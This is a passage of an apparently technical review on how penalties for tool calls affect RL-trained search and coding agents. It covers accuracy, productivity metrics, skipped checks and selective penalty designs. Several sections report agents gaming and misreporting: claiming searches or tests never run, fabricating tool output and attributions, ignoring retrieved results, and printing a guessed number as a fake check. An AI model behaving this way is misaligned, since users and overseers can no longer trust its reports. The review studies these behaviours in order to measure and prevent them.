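where C is the cost of the cheapest tool and η appears to be the deduction for a wrong answer. With C = 1 and η = 0, this is the break-even rule from the previous section. A deduction for wrong answers lowers the bar. With λ = 0.1 and η = 1, a tool needs to raise accuracy by only 5 points to be worth using, instead of 10.

The next step of the proof covers training once direct answers earn more. GRPO reinforces attempts that beat their group's average, so a good tool can still become more common for a while if the other tools are bad enough to keep the average down. As direct answers become more common, the average rises. Suppose direct answers earn 0.50, the best tool earns 0.48 and the tools together average 0.40. Once direct answers make up more than 80% of attempts, the group average is above 0.48, so training discourages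 even the best tool and direct answers become more common still. With only one tool, training discourages it from the start.

This process can reinforce itself even when the model would be wrong without tools. Early in training, the gain from a tool call can easily be smaller than the penalty, because the agent hasn't yet learned to write good queries or use the results.

In Tang and colleagues' own design, accuracy depended heavily on when the penalty began. The design penalizes only searches that the current model could have done without, and only once accuracy has stopped improving. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 46.5% and 2.26 for outcome-only training. When they applied the same penalty from the beginning, the agent made 0.18 fewer searches per question (0.95), but its accuracy was 4.9 points lower (40.9%).

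A penalty can also do damage that barely shows up in average accuracy. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with a bonus that grew with the share of reasoning steps that were neither over-search nor under-search. The agent received the bonus only for correct answers in the right format. They detected over-search much as they did in *Search Wisely*, but gave the model each search query by itself instead of a truncated transcript. As before, a step without a search counted as under-search if its content was wrong.

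They then trained a version whose bonus depended only on over-search. The share of needless searches fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, and accuracy went from 59.3% to 58.8%, a difference well within chance. But the share of unsearched steps with wrong content rose from 47.5% to 52.7%. The version whose bonus depended only on under-search reached 63.3% accuracy and had wrong content in just 16.9% of unsearched steps, while its share of needless searches rose only to 6.6%. In this setting, reducing under-search helped far more than reducing over-search.

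### Why correct answers per call is a poor measure

Wang and colleagues highlight a measure they call tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls on a test. Their headline improvement of 215% is for the larger PPO agent on NQ, where accuracy didn't improve, so the whole gain came from making fewer calls.

Productivity rises whenever accuracy falls by a smaller proportion than calls do. For the small PPO agent on NQ, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, a relative drop of 12%, while calls fell by 42%. Productivity therefore rose by 51%. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the penalty had made the agent much better, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

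On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each combine two facts, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained using OTC with GRPO answered 25.0% correctly with 0.78 searches per question, while the one trained using OTC with PPO answered 39.1% correctly with 1.83. The GRPO agent was less accurate but had higher productivity, measured as correct answers per search (0.32, compared with 0.21 for the PPO agent).

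The scores and search counts on Bamboogle are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested on 64 questions. If so, the PPO agent got 25 right answers from 117 searches and the other agent got 16 from 50. With so few questions, the gap in accuracy could be partly luck. At face value, the PPO agent got nine more right answers from 67 more searches, or about one for every seven. Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer matters to the user, which tool productivity doesn't measure.

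Tool productivity, the number of correct answers per call, also counts answers that needed no tool. On TriviaQA, the larger GRPO agent was right on 59.7% of questions with only 0.43 searches per question, or 1.39 correct answers per search. It must have answered at least a sixth of all the questions correctly without searching. An agent that never searches has infinite productivity if it guesses a single answer correctly. Cost per correct response, the measure that Xie and colleagues used, avoids this extreme because it also counts the model's own writing. But a wrong answer adds little to the total if the agent made it up quickly. The simplest solution is to report accuracy and calls separately.

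### What separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones

Wang and colleagues emphasize model size as the explanation, noting that the larger models keep their accuracy under OTC and that the savings grow with size. The PPO results fit this, since the small model lost accuracy on six benchmarks and the larger one on only one. But with GRPO the small model gained accuracy on all seven, and the 7-billion-parameter agent that Yan and colleagues trained lost accuracy on all five of their benchmarks. Size probably helps to the extent that a larger model knows more, but a range of 3 to 7 billion parameters is too narrow to say much about its effect.

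The strength of the penalty matters less than one might expect, at least for penalties that apply to every call. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions in 22 languages, with a translator as its tool. They varied the strength of both a flat deduction and OTC, and every setting ended at the same low level of tool use. GRPO rescales rewards within a group of attempts, so a small penalty can count as much as a large one when all the attempts are correct. This probably explains the result, but Jayarao and colleagues used a related algorithm, not GRPO itself.

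Two other experiments avoid the rescaling, and neither shows a clear loss of accuracy. *R²* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use visual tools, with a penalty that depends on whether the question needs a tool. It divides differences in penalty by a fixed budget of calls instead of the spread within the group. The agent made 12% fewer calls than one trained with ordinary GRPO, at comparable accuracy. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a model chooses tools for questions about genomics, and training calculates the expected reward over every candidate choice instead of sampling a few attempts. With a penalty on extra tools, the model used 1.19 tools per question by the end of training, compared with 2.19 without the penalty. Its best accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 49.2% without it, a difference that could be chance on 1,200 questions.

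The size of the bonus does affect accuracy in HiPRAG. With a larger bonus, the agent loses more reward for needless searches and for wrong steps taken without searching. Accuracy was 59.3%, 59.6%, 64.1% and 62.5% at bonus weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Wu and colleagues think the highest weight made the agent too cautious, so that it favoured short plans and was less willing to add steps that might have corrected a mistake.

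Which calls are penalized seems to matter more than the size of the penalty. *DeepDive* (2025) penalized only redundant searches, for an agent that answers questions requiring long web research. The agent made about 14% fewer calls and was more accurate later in training. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use chemistry tools from a reward for making the calls on a reference list. With no penalty for extra calls, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, while the list averaged 3.15. Half of its calls were repeats, and 97% of its attempts used up the allowance without giving an answer. When the reward also penalized calls outside the list, the agent made about three calls per question and always finished. That kind of penalty requires knowing in advance which calls are needed, which developers of search agents usually don't.

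The timing of the penalty made a difference of nearly five points in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but the penalty doesn't always have to start late. OTC has no penalty-free first stage, and it did well with GRPO. However, its GRPO variant doesn't penalize calls up to the number that a correct attempt has needed, which protects an agent while it is still learning to search.

Whether penalizing calls lowers accuracy depends most clearly on how much the model can do from memory. Jayarao and colleagues could test this directly because their model already knew some of the languages well and others hardly at all. They also tried a selective penalty, which applies only when the model has shown that it can solve the question without help. The agent trained with it earned as much reward overall as one that could translate without penalty. In the languages the model knew best, the flat penalty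 and OTC did slightly better than the selective one, scoring 82.0% and 82.7% on multiple-choice questions, against 80.7%.

In languages with less training data, the ranking reversed. The flat penalty scored 48.7% on multiple-choice questions and OTC 50.2%, while the selective penalty reached 74.5%. On mathematics, the scores were 51.5%, 42.2% and 61.2%, respectively. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the losses to lucky answers. Even when the model can't read the question, it sometimes gets the answer right without translating, and the penalty then discourages the translated attempts that were right for good reason. Such luck is common on multiple-choice questions, where an agent trained without a translator scored 54.0%, more than the agents trained with the flat penalty or OTC.

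## What do agents do in place of the calls they skip?

An accuracy score shows how many right answers an agent loses when it makes fewer tool calls, but not what the user gets instead. An agent that skips a search can guess from memory, say that it doesn't know, or write as if it had looked the answer up. Experiments with call penalties rarely count these outcomes separately. Most of the evidence comes from agents that were never penalized for tool calls. It describes how they behave when they don't use a tool, which happens more often under an effective penalty.

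### Wrong answers from memory

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues measured how often search agents are wrong at the steps where they don't search. They tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both built on a 7-billion-parameter model, on four benchmarks of multi-step questions. The procedure had three stages:

1. QwQ-32B, a separate reasoning model, split each transcript into steps. A step with reasoning but no query counted as a step without a search.
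2. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, answered the question that the agent had been trying to answer at that step.
3. QwQ-32B compared the two answers, and each mismatch counted as under-search.

R1-Searcher's answers failed this comparison at 63% of its steps without a search, and Search-R1's failed at 34%. On questions where R1-Searcher never searched, its failure rate was above 72%. On questions where Search-R1 had searched four times, it failed at 48.7% of its steps without a search, so an agent that has searched a lot can still guess at the next step.

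One of their examples asks which country the football club Sul America Esporte Clube is in. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with an outcome-only reward reasoned that the name sounded Portuguese or Spanish and that the club could be in Argentina or Colombia. It said it would guess, and answered Argentina. The club is in Brazil, South America's one large Portuguese-speaking country, so the agent didn't follow its own clue that the name might be Portuguese. Yet the same agent ran a search "to ensure accuracy" when asked who the first US president was. It should have searched for the club and not the president, but a penalty on the total number of searches doesn't directly teach an agent which questions need a search.

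Neither 7-billion-parameter agent was penalized for its tool calls, so the 63% and 34% are a baseline and don't measure the effect of penalties. The rates include reasoning errors as well as bad guesses. Because GPT-4o's answer is used as the reference, a correct step also counts as wrong whenever GPT-4o is mistaken.

A penalty could raise or lower these rates. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps without a search and gets 34 of them wrong. A penalty then makes it skip 50 more searches, mostly for things it knows, and it gets 10 of those steps wrong. The error rate falls from 34% to 29% (44 out of 150), although the agent makes 10 more mistakes. If it skips searches for things it doesn't know, both the error rate and the number of mistakes rise. In the HiPRAG experiments, the error rate rose when the bonus discouraged only over-search, which suggests that the agent gave up some searches it needed.

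A simpler sign of under-search is that an agent makes fewer searches than the question requires reasoning steps. On MuSiQue, R1-Searcher did this on 21.8% of questions and answered only 13% of those correctly, compared with 32% when the two numbers matched. Search-R1 did it on only 8.8% of questions and answered 20% of those correctly, compared with 31% when the numbers matched. Some of this gap must come from the difficulty of the questions, because both agents also did poorly (17% correct) when they made more searches than there were steps.

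Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, found a similar pattern in agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters they trained on exact-match answers alone. They looked for three faults across seven benchmarks: answering from memory when the question needs outside information, repeating a query, and writing a malformed or meaningless query. At least one of these appeared in 23.4% of the smaller agent's attempts. The smaller agent was right on 19.8% of the attempts with a fault and 52.0% of those without one. The larger agent was right on 17.4% of the attempts with a fault and 56.9% of those without one.

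These figures pool the three faults, so they don't show how much damage failing to search does by itself. But the smaller agent retrieved the answer in 43% of its faulty attempts, which it couldn't have done without searching. It therefore failed to search in at most 57% of them.

They addressed this by training in two stages. In the first, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, regardless of the agent's final answer. In the second, the reward depends only on the outcome, as usual. The smaller agent's share of faulty attempts fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and its accuracy was 8.0% higher than with outcome-only training (5.6% higher for the larger agent). In their experiments, the plain retrieval reward generally worked better than a version of the first stage that also penalized faults such as duplicate queries.

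### Skipped checks

A search for new information can replace a guess with a fact, whereas a verification call usually leaves the answer unchanged because it tests something the agent already has. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents, which use tests, compiler errors and type checkers to judge code they have already written.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies data-analysis agents whose tools may return corrupted data. It compares two versions of an agent that does the task twice. In one, the second run doesn't see the first answer, and the agent keeps the second answer. In the other, the second run receives the first answer as an untrusted claim to check against the source data. A second attempt might help just by giving the agent another chance to find the evidence, so this comparison isolates the value of checking.

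The expected gain in accuracy from a check is

gain = (1 − q) × d × f − q × h,

where q is the chance that the answer is already right, d is the chance that the check exposes a wrong answer, f is the chance that the agent then finds the right one, and h is the chance that the check talks the agent out of a right answer. With q = 0.8, d = 0.7, f = 0.5 and h = 0.02, the gain is 0.07 − 0.016 = 0.054. That is less than a fixed penalty of λ = 0.1, so the agent earns more by not checking. Even a perfect check can't gain more than 1 − q. Once an agent is right more than 90% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 makes every check a loss.

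The training reward also misses part of the value of a check. If a check shows that the answer is wrong and the agent can't find the right one, the agent can at least warn the user, but training gives no reward for the warning.

A penalty based on the number of calls applies to checks like any other call, because it doesn't depend on what each call was for. The GRPO variant of OTC penalizes calls beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. If one attempt finds the answer in a single search and doesn't check it, an equally correct attempt that adds a check keeps only 87% of its reward.

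Some checks also take many calls. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents repair software and use a program called a verifier to test a mathematical proof of the result. The agents made about 2.6 calls per passing verdict with one verifier and more than five with another, where they averaged 8.55 calls and 1.52 passes. Agents often learn what is wrong with a proof from a failed call. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for 8.55 calls would be 0.855, nearly the whole reward for a correct answer.

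No published experiment seems to have trained agents with and without a call penalty and then counted the tests, code runs or second sources they skipped. The OTC mathematics experiments come closest, because the agents used a code interpreter and their calls fell by at least half. But the total number of calls doesn't show how many of the skipped calls were checks and how many were calculations.

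Studies of finished coding agents show where a penalty might do harm. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that write programs for engineering simulations. In 15 of the failed submissions (6.0%), the agent changed its code after testing and submitted it without retesting. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, altered the formula for permanent deformation after its tests had passed. Rerunning the tests usually changes nothing, so agents have an obvious reason to skip that call when calls reduce their reward.

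Most coding agents run some tests; *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) puts the figure at 99.7%. But agents that ran the project's own test suite had no fewer of the errors that the study calls "silent misses". In the engineering study, one program passed the agent's tests but failed all six official checks, and two others failed most of theirs. Skipping weak tests would reduce accuracy only slightly, and a tool-call penalty gives the agent no reason to write better ones.

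There is also evidence that some checks are not worth making. While developing *Vestrum* (2026), a system that learns how to organise an agent's work, the developers tested an auditor that tried to break the finished result with test cases. On one task it raised successes from 11 out of 15 to between 13 and 15. On six other tasks the difference was within noise, and the auditor used 3.2 times as many tokens. They also recorded that a rule to verify every answer led the system to second-guess correct ones, the effect represented by h in the formula above.

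Coding agents can also make fewer calls without harm. One command-line call can contain several commands, which the annotation rules in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) allow for, so an agent can finish a program and test it in the same call. The test would then add nothing to a per-call penalty. A search agent cannot do this if its tool accepts one query at a time, so skipped checks are probably a bigger risk for search than for coding.

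### Wrong, overconfident or misreporting

An agent that answers from memory can fail its user in three ways, and each takes different evidence to detect.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent gives the wrong date. | Compare the answer with the reference. |
| Overconfidence | The agent states a guess as a fact. | Compare stated certainty with accuracy over many questions. |
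| Misreporting | The agent claims a search that it never ran. | Compare the message with the log of tool calls. |

Error, overconfidence and misreporting can occur separately. If the correct answer is Brazil, an agent that answers "probably Argentina, but I haven't checked" is wrong without being overconfident, and one that says "I looked it up: Brazil" after no search is right but has misreported what it did. The outcome-only reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A call penalty lowers the reward when an agent really checks but not when it falsely claims to have checked, because none of the call penalties described so far depends on whether the agent's message matches its log. This is a reason to worry about misreporting, though it isn't evidence that penalties cause it.

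The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), from ByteDance, describes a case where all three failures occur together. Pistis is a family of models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that can search the web and run code. One question included a picture of a lunar rover and asked for the date in 2024 when its cancellation was announced. The model recognised the VIPER rover, then wrote that it couldn't use the internet, although it had a search tool. It went through four possible dates, wrote "I'm really not sure", and settled on August 28. The correct answer was July 17.

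The model did not run a search to resolve the doubt in its reasoning, and it did not warn of that doubt in its final answer. It wrote that NASA's Acting Deputy Chief Scientist had publicly confirmed the cancellation on August 28, citing budgetary and technical concerns. The model had invented this attribution.

The Pistis developers don't describe any penalty per call, and they give individual cases without reporting how often the behaviour occurs, so this example shows only that it can occur without a penalty. They do report that many websites block automated visitors, and that when the tool for loading pages kept failing during training, the model learned to use it less. An agent can therefore learn to avoid an unreliable tool even if calls carry no penalty.

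Overconfidence is harder to measure, because a single answer can't show it. Wu and colleagues found indirect evidence that a model's confidence is related to its accuracy. They sampled five responses to each question from each of four agents with 3 billion parameters, then compared the responses whose search queries the model had written with the most and the least certainty. The more certain group was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. However, this measures certainty about the wording of a query, not whether an agent can detect when its memory is unreliable, which is the judgement a call penalty relies on. The football-club example suggests that a model can detect that it is guessing and carry on anyway.

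Misreporting is best documented in coding agents, whose logs record every test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four of these agents and confirmed 13 of the 15 cases of over-claiming it flagged. In two cases, the agent said the work was complete, but none of the hidden tests passed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more direct form called tool bypass, in which a model makes up a tool's output instead of calling the tool.

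It is unclear how often agents falsely claim to have verified something. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied eight coding models and cautions that its labels don't establish a rate of false claims, because most of the models' verification claims remain unaudited or unresolved. Some developers try to prevent false claims by instruction. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reproduces an instruction file that forbids an agent to claim success without "fresh verification evidence" and calls skipping a step "lying, not verifying".

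These studies tested finished models, and developers rarely publish the rewards they trained them with, so we can't tell from the results whether a call penalty contributed. OpenAI has explained the cause of one such behaviour, which it called "calculator hacking", in a passage quoted by Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched, and this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. This reward was the opposite of a call penalty, which shows that rewarding calls can also produce false claims about them.

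### Training that makes invented tools more common

Reinforcement learning itself may contribute to the tendency to fill gaps. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test from 296 tools, each paired with a question that only that tool could answer. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A second model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

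They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. As its reward rose, it invented and misused tools more often. To rule out that the model was simply overusing what it had practised, they trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools, and these errors again became more frequent. They conclude that strengthening reasoning itself causes the increase.

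Another explanation fits the mathematics result equally well. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so the training never rewards a model for saying that it can't solve one. The model may learn to always produce something, whether or not its reasoning improves. A comparison without further training helps to separate the two explanations. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. With the irrelevant tool present, switching thinking on raised the rate of misuse from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 46.6% to 50.7%, a difference of only 12 questions. With no tools available, the rates stayed below 9% in both models.

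The experiments did not penalise tool calls, and a penalty discourages the use of a tool without removing it. They are still relevant because search agents learn by the same kind of training, so a penalised agent may already be inclined to invent things when it doesn't call a tool. Yin and colleagues also found that instructions in the prompt did little to reduce this inclination. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced the invented tools but made the model less useful.

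### Calls made for show

Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by calling a tool and ignoring the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking, where the agent earns its reward for well-formed calls and right answers but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return. They argue that agents can do this more easily with retrieval tools than with calculators or code interpreters. If a program gives the wrong number, the error usually shows, but an agent can ignore a retrieved passage, answer from memory and earn full reward.

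In one test, researchers replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers, carried on as though it had found the information and announced what it would check next. The researchers say the behaviour was consistent across questions but report one example and no rate.

Their other evidence is less direct. When they trained a version of DeepResearcher with a wider choice of information sources, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads pages. They treat this as a sign of hacking, because the agent had stopped distinguishing between its tools. It could also mean that web search was the most useful tool for these questions, although the version with more sources was slightly less accurate on five of the seven benchmarks.

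The Pistis developers found that when they allowed too many rounds on tasks that use a code interpreter, the model sometimes generated blank images just to use up the rounds. In another case, it had to count how many objects in a chart were preferred by more than 90% of people. It estimated three by eye, wrote a program that only printed that number, and then cited the output as confirmation. The right answer was zero. This false check would pass a test based only on whether the agent called a tool.

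A call penalty should do the least harm when it removes calls like these. If the answer doesn't depend on the result, dropping the call saves money and leaves accuracy unchanged. The transcript also shows more accurately how the agent reached its answer, since it no longer includes a search that played no part. But a penalty can't make the agent use the results of the calls it keeps.

Ma and colleagues tried to train that directly. After each tool response, their agent must say whether the response was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The reward then has three parts of equal weight:

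- A citation score checks that the cited passages exist and that the citations agree with the verdict on helpfulness.
- A sensitivity score tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The training software replaces a passage that the agent called helpful with an irrelevant one, and the agent scores higher if it then becomes less likely to say "helpful".
- An answer score begins mainly as a measure of how well the cited passages support the answer and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

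The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent scored 67.2% on HotpotQA and 78.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% for DeepResearcher with the same sources. The agent was first trained on examples written by GPT-5, so the reward doesn't account for all of its performance. But an agent trained only on those examples scored 45.5% and 41.9%.

Under this reward, an agent that answers from memory gets no citation or sensitivity score, so even a correct answer earns less than a third of the maximum. A correct, well-cited answer after a search earns about two thirds or more. The design therefore rewards the agent for searching even when it knows the answer, which risks the over-search that call penalties are meant to prevent.

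### What a decisive test would report

To test how a call penalty affects honesty, an experimenter would train two agents that differ only in the penalty and report how often each answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains. The invented numbers in the table show why reporting accuracy alone isn't enough.

| Agent | Searches per question | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.4 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
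| Penalty, outcome A | 1.2 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Penalty, outcome B | 1.2 | 43% | 55% | 2% |

Outcomes A and B would look identical in a study that reported only accuracy and the number of searches. In A, the penalty halves the searches but adds two wrong answers per hundred questions. In B, it also turns 18 abstentions per hundred questions into wrong answers.

For this test, the agent trained without a penalty needs to abstain sometimes. BAPO reports that search agents trained on outcomes alone almost never abstain, so a penalty would have few abstentions to remove and the test could miss the harm. The experimenter would need to start from a reward that gives abstention some value and include unanswerable questions, where every definite answer is wrong.

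Detecting misreporting requires two further measurements. One compares each claim in the final message ("I searched", "all tests pass") with the log of calls. The other repeats the test by Ma and colleagues, replacing tool results with empty text to see whether the answer changes. Measuring the difference between two agents' wrong-answer rates with a margin of error of about three percentage points takes roughly 2,000 questions per agent. Each agent would also need several training runs, since one run can differ from another by more than three points.

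## Can a charge fall only on the calls that were not needed?

A penalty can spare useful calls only if the training software can estimate which calls are useful. Jayarao and colleagues tried a selective penalty with such an estimate on their translation agent. In languages the model had barely learned, it kept far more accuracy than uniform penalties did. Several designs for search agents also penalize selectively, which requires deciding for every training question whether the model needs to search. They differ mainly in the evidence they use to decide this.

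### Switching search off to see what the model knows

In SAAS, Tang and colleagues test the current model on each training question as it comes up. The model makes eight attempts, four with search switched off and four with search available. The results put the question into one of three classes:

- *No search needed*: at least two of the four attempts without search are right. Every search in a correct attempt then costs 0.05.
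- *Search needed*: none of the attempts without search is right, but at least one attempt with search is. Only searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt cost 0.05 each.
- *Undetermined*: everything else, such as a question that one attempt got right from memory. Searches cost nothing.

Suppose a question is in the second class and its correct attempts made two, two and four searches. The attempt with four loses 0.1 for its two extra searches, and the others lose nothing. If the question were in the first class, that attempt would lose 0.2 for its four searches.

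The penalty applies only to correct answers, and an attempt can include at most five searches, so a correct answer always keeps at least 0.75. By the argument used earlier for the 0.9 multiplier, a perfectly trained agent would therefore reach at least three quarters of its best possible score. GRPO can still magnify a deduction of 0.05 when every attempt in a group is right, but the magnified penalty mostly discourages searches on questions that the model has just answered from memory at least twice, or searches that a correct attempt did without.

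The penalty started after accuracy had stopped improving. The 3-billion-parameter agent's searches then fell from about 2.0 per question to below 1.0. Its score dipped slightly and then held steady, without the collapse seen under a fixed penalty.

The repeated testing also improves accuracy. Tang and colleagues tried a version that classified the questions only once, using the untrained model. It reached 42.8% accuracy, 3.0 points below the full method, with 1.07 searches per question. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy more, by 4.9 points.

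The larger agents show where the remaining losses occur. This table compares SAAS with outcome-only training for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%), outcome-only → SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9 → 74.0 | 2.26 → 0.56 |
| PopQA | 48.0 → 47.4 | 2.40 → 1.01 |
| NQ | 48.3 → 47.8 | 2.32 → 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6 → 53.6 | 3.02 → 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2 → 45.9 | 3.86 → 1.18 |
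| MuSiQue | 25.3 → 22.6 | 3.63 → 1.30 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8 → 49.6 | 3.10 → 1.02 |
| Average | 50.2 → 48.7 | 2.94 → 0.97 |

On the three benchmarks of single-fact questions, the agent cut its searches by at least half and its scores fell by almost nothing. On three of the four benchmarks that combine facts, its scores fell by between 2.7 and 4.0 points. On the fourth, Bamboogle, it gained 0.8 points, but that looks like a single question, since all the Bamboogle scores are multiples of 0.8. MuSiQue questions need at least two facts, and the agent averaged 1.3 searches on them, so it must have taken many of those facts from memory. Tang and colleagues measured needless searches in two ways but did not measure searching too little, which is the more likely problem here.

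HiPRAG, whose bonus discourages both over-search and under-search, was slightly more accurate than SAAS with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 49.8% with 2.19 searches per question. It made about 110 more searches than SAAS for each additional right answer. With the 3-billion-parameter model, HiPRAG was less accurate than SAAS and searched more, at 43.6% with 1.89 searches per question.

SAAS didn't remove over-search either. Its agents still searched on 46% to 61% of the questions they could answer from memory, depending on the model, compared with 100% for the outcome-only agents. The share of individual searches that were redundant fell further for the 7-billion-parameter agent, from 15.4% to 6.3%.

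### Labels made before training

Yan and colleagues tested the model only once, before training began. Their 7-billion-parameter model made eight attempts without tools at each of 6,549 questions about images. They labelled a question "tool-free" if any attempt was right and "tool-required" if all eight were wrong. About 34% of the questions were tool-free.

Their reward then pays the agent for matching the label:

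reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.2 × behaviour + 0.1 × format

The behaviour score is 1 if the agent calls a tool on a question that requires one, or answers directly on a question that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. A necessary call therefore raises the reward, which removes the conflict attributed to MMSearch-R1's 0.9 multiplier.

The agent trained this way was more accurate than the one with the 0.9 multiplier on all five benchmarks, by 3.4 to 7.0 points. Compared with the agent that had neither a penalty nor a behaviour score, it was 0.1 to 3.2 points better on four benchmarks and 3.3 points worse on MMSearch, the smallest. On SimpleVQA, where the model's memory was best, it searched on 74.7% of questions instead of 99.0% and lost no accuracy. Searches fell less on the other benchmarks, where it still searched on 88% to 97% of questions.

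The behaviour score can nevertheless act as a heavy penalty on a wrongly labelled question. On a tool-free question, answering from memory earns 0.7 × p0 + 0.3 on average, where p0 is the chance of being right from memory. Searching earns 0.7 × p1 + 0.1, where p1 is the chance of being right after a search. So searching pays only when

p1 − p0 > 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

If the label is right, p0 is high and the agent loses little by following the label. If the agent answers correctly from memory only 10% of the time and a search would raise this to 35%, it should still guess.

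The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. On a tool-free question that all eight attempts get wrong, an attempt that guessed scores 0.3 and one that searched scores 0.1, so GRPO reinforces the guess. SAAS avoids this by not penalizing searches when the answer is wrong.

Yan and colleagues also tried weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which raise the break-even gain from 29 to 50 points. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.8 points, which they regard as stable but which is a large part of the gap between their method and the 0.9 multiplier. The agent searched about as often as before on most benchmarks, so skipped searches can't explain most of the loss.

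### How often luck produces the wrong label

A model that rarely knows an answer will sometimes guess it, and eight attempts give it eight chances. If it is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight is

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

For p = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. So a question that the model gets wrong nine times out of ten has a 57% chance of being labelled as needing no search.

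The table gives the chance that a question counts as answerable from memory under four rules. Yan and colleagues use the first, and SAAS uses the last.

| Chance of being right from memory | 1 success in 8 | 2 successes in 8 | 1 success in 4 | 2 successes in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 1% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 34% | 5% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% | 76% | 35% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 82% |

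Requiring two successes in four attempts cuts the chance of wrongly counting the 10% question as answerable from 57% to 5%. The 30% question still has about one chance in three of counting as answerable, although the model gets it wrong 70% of the time. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options succeeds 25% of the time, so the earlier rule would count such a question as answerable 90% of the time, and the two-in-four rule 26% of the time.

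The damage to a whole training set depends on how much the model knows. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 questions right 90% of the time and each of the others right 5% of the time. If a question needs one success in eight attempts to get the tool-free label, about 300 of the 900 unknown questions get it along with the 100 known ones, so about three quarters of the labels are due to luck. If it needs two successes in four, about 13 unknown questions get it, and only about 11% of the labels are due to luck.

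Tang and colleagues tested thresholds from one to four successes in four attempts with the 3-billion-parameter model. A threshold of one success gave 43.1% accuracy with 1.05 searches, and two gave 45.8% with 1.13. This fits the lucky-guess account, since the looser rule led to fewer searches and more errors. But accuracy also fell at three successes (43.7%) and four (43.0%), where the calculation predicts fewer wrong labels. A stricter rule puts fewer questions in the class where every search is penalized, so the agent should have searched more without losing accuracy. Tang and colleagues think that stricter thresholds make the estimates less stable, but differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

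Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, marking a question as tool-required when the model knows the fact but all its attempts fail for some other reason. Yan and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 tool-required questions by hand and with GPT-4o, and confirmed that 78.5% needed outside knowledge, with a margin of error of about six points. In the rest, the model had the knowledge but reasoned badly, though they argue that a search can still help there by confirming the facts.

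This check looked for questions wrongly labelled tool-required, which lead to needless searches. Questions wrongly labelled tool-free do more harm because they teach the agent to guess, and the 57% figure suggests that the tool-free labels needed an audit more than the tool-required ones.

Averaging is another way to reduce the effect of luck. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes ReasonRAG, which scores a step by continuing from it several times and averaging the results, with a discount for longer continuations. With ten continuations, one lucky success adds at most a tenth of the full score instead of changing a label.

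### The fewest calls on record

OTC's GRPO variant compares each attempt with n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far, instead of labeling questions, so a single lucky guess can set n too low. Suppose a question needs two searches and n is 2. A correct attempt with two searches earns the full reward of 1. If another attempt then guesses the answer correctly without searching, n drops to 0, the cosine formula applies, and a correct attempt with two searches earns 0.71. Later attempts can't raise n, because it is a minimum.

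If the agent is right 10% of the time from memory and 45% of the time after two searches, searching still gives a higher average reward (0.32 against 0.10). But if it is right 35% of the time from memory, guessing gives the higher average reward, even though it lowers the agent's accuracy by ten points.

*LightSearcher* keeps the same kind of record. The reward for an answer that scores at least 0.8 for word overlap with the reference is

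0.5 × overlap + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × (m − n)),

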